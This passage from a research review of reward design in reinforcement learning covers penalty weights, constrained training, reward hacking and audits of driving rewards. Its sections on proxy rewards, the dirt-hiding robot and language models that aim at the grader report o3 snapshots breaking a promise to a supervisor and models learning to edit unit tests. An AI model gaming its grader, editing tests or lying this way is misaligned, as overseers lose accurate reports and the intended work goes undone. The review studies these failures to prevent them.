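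Girgis and colleagues also did little tuning of the fixed weights. They tried two sets, each with two ways of combining the weights. Each training run took nearly 20 hours on eight high-end processors, so a search as large as the one in the video game study would have taken a lot of computing time. Both sets were plausible guesses that failed, but a proper search might have found better weights.

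### When the size of the penalty makes no difference

In some experiments, changing a penalty weight hardly changes the agent's behaviour. Girgis and colleagues trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid on which a fifth of the tiles were lava, and varied the weight of the lava penalty from 0.01 to 1. When they summed the rewards before the algorithm normalised them, even the smallest weight reduced lava visits almost to the minimum.

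The normalisation explains this. Suppose that no agent in a group reaches the goal, so that their rewards differ only by the lava penalty. If agent i steps on lava c_i times, its reward is −λ·c_i, and the algorithm calculates

(−λ·c_i + λ·mean(c)) / (λ·std(c)) = −(c_i − mean(c)) / std(c)

When no agent reaches the goal, the weight λ cancels out, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same influence as a penalty of 1. When some agents reach it, λ no longer cancels completely, but each term's influence still depends on how much that term varies within the group. Girgis and colleagues avoided this by normalising each term separately before applying the weights. The lava rate then changed gradually with the penalty.

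This complicates the arithmetic that designers use to check a reward. When an algorithm normalises in this way, the ratio between two terms during learning can be quite different from their ratio in the reward, and it can change from one group of attempts to the next.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, tested penalties in a simulated tutoring system. The tutor earns reward for keeping a student engaged, and one of its options is engaging but teaches nothing. In a task with 25 concepts, varying the penalty for failing to teach from 0.05 to 5 made no difference, and the penalised tutors did no better than tutors without a penalty.

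It is less clear why the tutoring penalty failed. In the simplest tutoring task, the tutor chooses once between the empty option, which earns 1 point, and teaching, which earns 0.6, so any penalty above 0.4 makes teaching the better choice. If a penalty of 5 has no effect in a larger task, the cause may be the training algorithm or the events the penalty covers, and a larger weight would not help. Because the lava penalty worked fully at its smallest value and the tutoring penalty did not work at its largest, a designer who sees no change after increasing a weight cannot tell whether the original weight was already sufficient.

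### A well-tuned penalty on a walking robot

Fixed penalties do better when researchers tune them carefully. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk fast without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in any direction. They chose the settings for every method by grid search, which makes this the fairest comparison of the group.

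Their own method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at each step from an estimate x of how far the robot tilts. With one limit τ, the weights are

penalty weight = min((x/τ)², 1)

speed weight = 1 − penalty weight

Speed has a weight of 0.75 at half the permitted tilt and zero at the limit, where the robot learns only to stay upright.

| Method | Steps over the limit during training | Final speed |
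| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO, which trains only on the penalties after a violation | 0 in 25,000 | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 m/s |

A robot trained only for speed also reached 0.6 metres per second, but tilted by more than 30 degrees. Under a Lagrangian method, the standard constrained approach, the robot tilted by about 20 degrees during training. The fixed penalty kept to the limit far better, but the robot moved more slowly. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe ROGER's speed advantage as 50%, but their figures of 0.6 and 0.3 metres per second make it twice as fast.

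These results weaken the claim that fixed penalties cannot keep an agent within a limit. With two penalties tuned by grid search, an agent did stay within the limit, but it was overcautious. The search becomes harder as the reward gains more terms, and Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong note that rewards for walking robots have had as many as 16.

A physical robot also learned to walk from scratch with ROGER. In five trials of about an hour each, it learned without falling and stayed within the limit. ROGER could not rule out falls for a simulated one-legged hopper, because a hopper loses its balance much more suddenly. The hopper did travel 20% further and use 57% less torque than with the default fixed weights, but those weights were not designed for these limits, so the comparison is less fair. The method depends on a quantity that rises gradually towards its limit, as tilt usually does. A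 collision either has or has not occurred, so a vehicle's designer would have to use something like the distance to the nearest person.

### Termination rules that weaken penalties

Some designers combine penalties with a rule that ends the episode after a violation. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues found a flaw in this combination while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon (*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, 2026).

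Their algorithm treats a violation as if it ended the episode with probability δ. It multiplies the reward at that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, while the simulation continues. For soft limits, such as joint speed, δ rises with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 0.25. For hard limits, such as not falling over, δ is 1.

Suppose the robot earns g points for its task and loses p points for using too much power. After a violation it receives

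(1 − δ)(g − p) = (1 − δ)·g − (1 − δ)·p

The rule reduces the penalty by the same fraction as the task reward. At δ = 0.25 the power penalty loses a quarter of its value, and at δ = 1 it disappears. The penalty therefore shrinks when it matters most, because a robot that exceeds its torque limit is usually also using a lot of power.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the combination gives the robot an incentive to violate its limits, but this is too strong if the robot can still expect a positive return. If g is 4 and p is 1 at every step, the robot loses 3 points per step after a hard violation. If g is 1 and p is 4, it avoids losing 3 points per step, so the violation becomes the best available move. The delivery vehicle that could earn more by hitting a person than by finishing its trip was in the second situation.

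Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace every penalty with a positive reward for good behaviour, such as exp(−p/μ), where the constant μ sets how quickly the reward falls as p grows. The total reward is then never negative, and a violation can only reduce it. They support their rule with this algebra and did not train a robot with ordinary penalties for comparison. The rule is sound for the lunar robot, whose episodes always last ten seconds. But Roy and colleagues point out that when a task ends on success, the agent may put off finishing in order to collect more positive rewards. For example, a delivery vehicle that earned points for every smooth step might never arrive.

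The researchers also tested the robots without the soft limits. The figures are the share of time that 5,000 simulated robots spent violating constraints on easy ground.

| Limit | With all limits | Without soft limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joints close to their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Feet not slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

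The limits clearly changed the robot's behaviour. But the experiment compared them only with having no soft limits at all, so it doesn't show whether well-tuned penalties would have done as well.

After training, the robot broke the speed limit 11.58% of the time because the designers had set two requirements that nearly contradict each other. The robot may move at no more than 0.25 metres per second, but the furthest targets are 2.5 metres away and an episode lasts 10 seconds. To reach those targets in time, it would have to travel at exactly the speed limit from the first moment. The 11.58% resulted from the maximum δ of 0.25 without anyone choosing it, much as the delivery vehicle's time outside its lane would result from a weight of −2.

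### What explicit limits leave unsolved

Much of the research on constrained training goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019. Its robots must reach goals or press buttons, and Safety Gym counts dangerous events separately from the reward. Belouadah and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simple methods can match or beat more complicated ones.

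Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The standard Lagrangian method finished above the limit on four tasks, three times by less than 2 and once by 5.5. A method with a penalty that grows steeply near the limit exceeded it on eight tasks. Another, which uses a separate network to adjust its penalty, exceeded it on only one, by 0.2. Their own method stayed below 25 on all nine, though they had chosen one of its settings separately for walking and navigation tasks. Stating a limit therefore doesn't guarantee that training will meet it, and adaptive penalties can do better than multipliers. Because the limit applies to the average, individual episodes can exceed it even when a method meets it.

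Many methods often exceed their limits during training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite tests on another four-legged robot in which one constrained method caused about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes and CRPO caused about 960. Violations this frequent rule out learning on a real road and make it risky to keep training a vehicle after deployment.

The cost function can also be wrong. In the tutoring study, one cost counts the steps in which a student practises something without learning it, but it leaves out the empty option. In a task with five concepts, the unconstrained tutor chose that option 93% of the time, so it had almost no opportunity to incur the cost. The worst tutor therefore looked best on this measure, with a total of 0.07 compared with 1.10 for the constrained tutor. Olukola and Rahimi set each limit as a fraction of what the unconstrained tutor incurs, which here would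 put the limit below 0.07 and favour the empty option. A second cost does count that option, but the constrained tutor still chose it 30% of the time on average, with large differences between training runs.

### How far the tasks resemble safety-critical ones

None of these experiments shows anything close to the reliability that a safety-critical system needs. In 5,000 episodes on the easiest terrain, with simulated soil, the lunar robot never fell, hit anything with its body or landed too hard. That is a good result, but the episodes total only 14 hours, so it is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one such failure every 4.6 hours. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also gave the robot an idealised view of the ground, without the shadows and dust that they expect on the Moon.

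The driving benchmark uses real scenes, but in its first stage the vehicle follows a four-second plan that it cannot correct. A tutoring system or a video game character would not normally count as safety-critical.

Real requirements also concern much rarer events. Roy and colleagues update their multipliers after measuring 2,000 steps. An agent that spends exactly 1% of its time in lava is there for about 20 of those steps, which is enough to tell whether it is near the limit. If the limit were one collision in a million steps, an agent exactly at that limit would have no collision in 499 out of 500 such samples. The multiplier would fall after almost every sample and jump after the next collision. A fixed penalty does not fluctuate this way, but the agent would hardly ever receive it.

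## Experiments on agents trained with an incomplete reward

Penalty weights are hard to choose even when the reward has a term for every requirement. A requirement without a term has a weight of zero, so an agent that maximises reward will break it whenever doing so increases the reward. An agent can also break a requirement that the reward measures through a stand-in, such as a sensor reading, because the stand-in can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. Reward hacking usually begins with a missing term or a stand-in of this kind.

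### How a better agent can do worse

Suppose the delivery company also wants at most one close pass of a cyclist per trip, but the reward counts only minutes saved. During training, the vehicle learns three ways to save time.

| What the vehicle has learned | Minutes saved | Close passes per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth acceleration | 2 | 0 |
| Smooth acceleration and better streets | 5 | 0 |
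| Both, and overtaking cyclists without waiting for a gap | 6 | 4 |

The first two discoveries do not harm cyclists, so an engineer who watched only the early stages would conclude that the reward works. The third saves another minute but violates the requirement, so a weaker agent that never learned to overtake would be a better product. More training, a larger network and finer steering control all help an agent find more behaviours, and it keeps those that save time regardless of their effect on cyclists.

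Stand-ins fail in much the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward learned from human ratings into two parts:

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

The reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality, s is a feature that the raters happened to reward, and α is the share of the reward that reflects true quality. If α = 0.8, an option with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 has a reward of 0.74, while one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 has a reward of 0.76. The agent chooses the second option despite its lower true quality, even though 80% of the reward's weight is on true quality.

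### Larger networks with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this systematically in four simulations: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty versions, called proxy rewards, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxy rewards and scored them on the true ones. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

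In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rises because the many cars on the motorway no longer have to make room, but average commuting time also rises because the passengers on the slip road never reach their destinations.

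The change was abrupt. Above a certain network size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward fell quickly. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and found it for four of the nine proxies. Grouping their results by the kind of fault gives this picture:

| Fault in the proxy reward | Proxies tested | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
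| Wrong weight on a term | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out or replacing a quantity in the reward did more damage than weighting it badly. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from nine proxy rewards, all chosen by the researchers. The result also depends on how an agent becomes more capable. With a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

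Insulin dosing was the one case where the true reward fell gradually. The proxy was the medical risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk, so most hospitals would probably call them safer, but they also used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit, so they are worth buying only if they prevent one.

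Similarly, in the COVID case, an agent with a larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward also counted the political support lost by acting before the public could see an epidemic. In all five harmful cases, the harm was to traffic flow, political support or money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable agents sacrifice what the reward omits, but it did not test a safety requirement such as avoiding collisions.

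### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical test. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. In symbols, the set of available policies must contain no π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

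Their main theorem is that if the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is the trivial case where one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

The proof uses the same weighted sum of action frequencies as the test for Markov rewards. A randomised policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Suppose x is the time saved and y is the room left for cyclists, and that the proxy is x while the true reward is x + y. A small shift that gains one unit of x and loses two of y raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. A shift that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward exists whenever the two weighted sums rank the policies differently.

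Almost every imperfect reward fails this test, and so would the four proxies that did no harm as networks grew in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. The theorem establishes that a bad exchange is available, not that training will lead to it. It also no longer holds if we consider only the deterministic policies, which are finite in number. If no two of them have the same true return, a small enough error in a weight does not change their ranking. But the designer does not know how small the error must be, just as they do not know how large a collision penalty must be.

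A strong correlation between proxy and true reward is not enough protection. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per agent and usually found it clearly positive, even where the true reward later fell. The exception was the slip-road example, the best-known failure in the study, where the correlation was negative and checking it would have caught the problem.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan took up this question in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). Suppose the correlation is ρ while a trusted policy is in control. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, a new policy satisfies

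true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D·√(1 − ρ²)) / ρ

where D measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the trusted one's. With ρ = 0.9 and D = 1, the true reward must improve once the proxy gains more than 0.44 standard deviations. With D = 10, the proxy has to gain 4.4. A correlation measured in ordinary traffic is therefore little help with a policy that parks cars on the slip road, which ordinary drivers never do. In tests that included the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations, they found that penalising changes in which states the agent visits worked better than the more common penalty on changes in its action probabilities.

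### A robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026) ran a much smaller experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, training a robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin, so covering dirt raises the sensor reading without earning any true reward.

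Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 and made no deliveries. The other, which did the task as intended, averaged a reading of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. A robot trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward, with some shaping to guide it towards the dirt, ended with a reading of 23 and no deliveries.

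The second version subtracted a penalty of 2 points for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. Osei calls it constrained, but it has a fixed penalty and sets no limit on these behaviours, so the robot is still trained on a single reward. The robot reached 23 on the sensor again, covered nothing and delivered two pieces. Because it covered nothing, the one penalty in its totals must be for a piece it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the final policy as free of this behaviour.

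Discounting may have contributed. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, but the penalty arrives at the last step. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 14 or more steps away counts for less than 1 point. Leaving aside the shaping reward, a robot that has not learned the way to the bin therefore gains by picking dirt up early and keeping it.

The second robot's training also differed in ways other than the penalty. It lasted 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first robot. The demonstrations evidently mattered a great deal, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from the penalty's.

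Osei also proves that in this grid the sensor's total gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. A hard cap of K penalised events would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K, but Osei did not train a robot under such a cap. The proof requires a complete list of the ways to cheat and a reliable way to detect each one. A designer who had both could subtract 1 point per event from the sensor's gain to get the number of deliveries directly. Real designers use a proxy because they lack that information.

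### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

An agent can also misbehave after training on a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a well-known example, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The reward matched what the designers wanted, but both behaviors earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished them.

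The delivery vehicle could fail like this even if its reward had a perfect stop-sign term. If every stop sign in the simulation comes with a white line on the road, the vehicle may learn to stop at white lines. The reward would have no error to correct, but varying the simulated roads would probably help.

Bad behaviour is a failure of specification only when the reward is wrong. In Osei's grid and the simulations of Pan and colleagues, the agents did what was rewarded, and a perfect optimiser would have done the same or worse. In the coin example, the designers already had a suitable reward but could not assume that the trained agent would behave well in a new environment. An engineer can tell which kind of failure has occurred by computing the reward for the bad behaviour, since a high value means the reward is wrong and a low value means the agent has generalised badly.

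### Language models that aim at the grader

Developers train large language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores each answer. A model may learn to do the task as intended, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two look identical.

The full paper on that study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates them by changing what the model believes about its grader. The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. No document shows a model acting on them. If each copy then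 writes in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model gives the grader more weight than users. The researchers used training instead of putting the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

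They then examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader on average. The results of comparisons between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed little, which suggests that the later snapshots had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

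In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree on whether finishing the task or being honest matters more.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
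| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents, so the first belief changed its behaviour little, while the second almost stopped the lying. This model would have looked trustworthy in an honesty test run by a grader known to value honesty.

A wrong reward may encourage this tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded passing the unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on one feature of code style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Training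 with a faulty reward on one kind of task seems to have taught the models to follow the grader's preferences on others, including tasks where the reward had no mistake.

The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect, which suggests that the increase is not inevitable. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may simply mean that the documents did not work.

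*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about reward becomes dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind can be practiced in 1,000 attempts. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it can be practiced in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. If the hypothesis holds for large models, this is a problem for designers, because varied training, the usual remedy for an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin, would also make agents more likely to learn to work out what the grader rewards.

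Arguments about which traits spread during training are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It tests the framework on several models and training set-ups. These measurements could help researchers check whether variety has the suggested effect.

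### Whether designers can predict these failures

A designer can often see before training that a reward could encourage unwanted behaviour. In Osei's grid, anyone reading the rules could notice that covering dirt takes one action and scores as much as a trip to the bin. In the slip-road simulation, asking which cars lower the average speed could have revealed the problem.

It is harder to predict when an agent will find an exploit. A company that first tried a small network in the traffic simulation would have seen good results and might then have switched to a larger one. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough, because the true reward can drop with little warning.

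The researchers also tested detectors, programs meant to flag bad policies after training by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One detector ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic simulation with a bottleneck, but only 45% of the time in the COVID simulation, which is worse than guessing. Another did so 88% of the time in the COVID simulation, but only 57% of the time for one of the proxy rewards in the slip-road simulation. An engineer who didn't know the failure in advance would not know which detector to use.

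Predicting how an agent will generalise from a correct reward is no easier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of those environments drove what the agents pursued. Designers can therefore check features such as the white line at the stop sign, but Brown and Young write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its goals in new environments.

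Some exploits depend on facts that appear nowhere in the reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. A designer could have foreseen that the agent would avoid shooting, but some agents also found a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which let them stay alive without flying.

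## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

In most experiments with incomplete rewards, researchers introduced the fault on purpose, so the results don't show how often designers make such mistakes when trying to write a good reward. Many researchers never have to write a reward because, as Roy notes, most work in reinforcement learning uses benchmarks that come with one. To learn about those who do, other researchers have audited published papers and watched specialists at work.

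### Nineteen papers on automated driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues specialising in automated driving. They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rule for ending a run, so they relied mostly on correspondence with the papers' authors.

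They then applied eight "sanity checks". A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result for the driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of for its outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Wrong preferences | A higher return for an outcome that nearly everyone thinks worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
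| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving pays off even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises the return | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Overlapping terms, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until the agent does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
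| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping is attractive in driving because a reward given only at the destination gives the agent little to learn from. The reward functions in the 13 papers penalised, among other things, leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering anywhere but straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on. Each of these penalties can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

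A safe method of shaping has existed since 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, these additions cancel out except for the first:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0)

Potential-based shaping adds rewards whose total depends only on the starting state, so no policy can increase that total. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that such shaping never changes how a reward function ranks two probability distributions over trajectories if both have the same distribution of starting states. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

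### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares two trips that are easy to rank. In one, the vehicle drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher return. Five of the nine illustrate the range:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
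| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town driving (the CARLA simulator's own reward) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks the car completely, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets a wreck. The delivery vehicle's first reward would also fail the check if a collision ended the run, because hitting a person halfway through a five-minute trip would give −2,500 points, which is better than the −3,000 for spending five minutes in the depot.

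An audit of this kind shows that the reward misstates the goal, since no reasonable company would prefer a certain crash to a cancelled trip, but it doesn't show how the trained agent drives. All nine rewards give the completed trip a higher return than the crash, so an agent that can drive safely has a reason to do so. Under the CARLA reward, an agent that crashes halfway loses about 500 points for the remaining distance. This deterrent shrinks as the vehicle nears its destination, and an agent that crashes ten metres before the end loses only about a dozen points.

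Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and distances, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting changes which policy has the highest return, and training may stop before the agent finds that policy. Engineers have to test the agent to learn how often it crashes.

### Break-even risk

The last two rewards in the table correctly rank staying parked above a certain crash. But a real trip carries only a small risk of a crash, and the reward determines how large that risk can be before staying parked becomes the better choice. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and G the return. At the break-even point,

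G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

and therefore

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip has a return of +10 if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a crash, while staying parked has a return of 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip is 100/110, or about 0.91, which means ten successful trips for every crash. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, the vehicle drives 105 kilometres per crash. For a vehicle that crashes even slightly less often than that, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

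By the same calculation, the junction reward breaks even at one crash per 0.11 kilometres and the LeTS-Drive reward at one per 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues mistakenly print a return of −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their break-even figure follows from −2,342.) The time limit also affects the result, because a parked vehicle loses points until time runs out. If LeTS-Drive's limit were four minutes instead of two, its reward would break even at one crash per 0.42 kilometres.

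Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates of how far US drivers travel per police-reported collision. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would be worthwhile at about 2,000 times such a teenager's crash rate. The comparison is rough because police reports miss some minor collisions and the figure for drunk teenagers relies on an estimated 37-fold increase in risk. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply. But these problems are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

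### What a large enough penalty does to learning

Suppose the company wants at most one crash per million kilometres, which is 100,000 trip lengths. With 0 for staying parked and +10 for success, a trip that ends in a crash must have a return of

−(100,000 − 0.5) · 10 = −999,995

or about −1,000,000. A single crash then outweighs the reward from nearly 100,000 successful trips.

The larger penalty makes learning harder at every stage. A vehicle that crashes once in 1,000 trips has already learned a great deal, but its expected return is about −990 points per trip, so it would do better to stay parked. With the smaller penalty, its expected return would be 9.9 points per trip, and it would keep driving.

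Near the break-even point, a larger crash penalty makes returns noisier. With a crash return of −100, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 32 points, and averaging over 1,000 trips reduces the standard error to 1 point. With −1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 3,200 points and the same precision takes ten million trips, so the agent would have great difficulty telling whether a small change in its driving had helped. Predicting returns with a neural network is also difficult, because a 0.1% error in the value of a crash is 1,000 points, as much as 100 successful trips earn.

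Knox and colleagues consider the objection to their test that an unskilled agent under a heavy collision penalty may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and then never move enough to improve. They answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision weight that they raise to its true value as the agent improves. In their view, the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives, because it represents what the company wants.

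They did not test either remedy. Braun and colleagues' button-pressing robots coped with a raised collision penalty only after learning from good examples, which is some support for starting from a reasonable policy. Raising the weight gradually resembles using a Lagrange multiplier, except that the designer fixes the final value in advance. With either remedy, an agent still needs ten million trips near the break-even point.

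The company would also have to decide what crash rate is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour's delay costs $20, one death is equivalent to about 21 billion steps of delay for the delivery vehicle, whereas the designer's first guess for hitting a person was 1,000 steps.

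Other terms are difficult to define. Knox and colleagues tried rewarding the share of the route that the vehicle completes, but noticed that a car that always stops halfway would earn the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, even though they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

### A later review of driving rewards

The audited papers date from 2017 to 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* covers some newer work, up to 2023, and finds many of the same weaknesses. The simplest collision term is a fixed penalty, the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine papers left out comfort. No paper strictly enforced the speed limit or had a way to relax one traffic rule when it conflicted with another. The two audits are not independent, since five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues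 studied in detail appear in both.

The size of a reward term acts as a weight, so the review goes too far in objecting that simply adding terms together gives safety the same weight as progress. LeTS-Drive adds its terms without weights, but it subtracts at least 500 points for a collision and only 0.1 for each step of delay. The review's more important finding is that nobody had built an automatic way to check a reward. It found only the eight manual checks, and says it is impractical to look by hand for every unwanted behaviour that a driving reward might encourage.

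### Trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained agent. The practice extends beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning specialists for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

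Trial and error catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no blatant loopholes, such as a car driving in circles to collect reward for progress. But designers test each reward with a particular algorithm, particular settings and a few environments, so the final reward may work only under those conditions.

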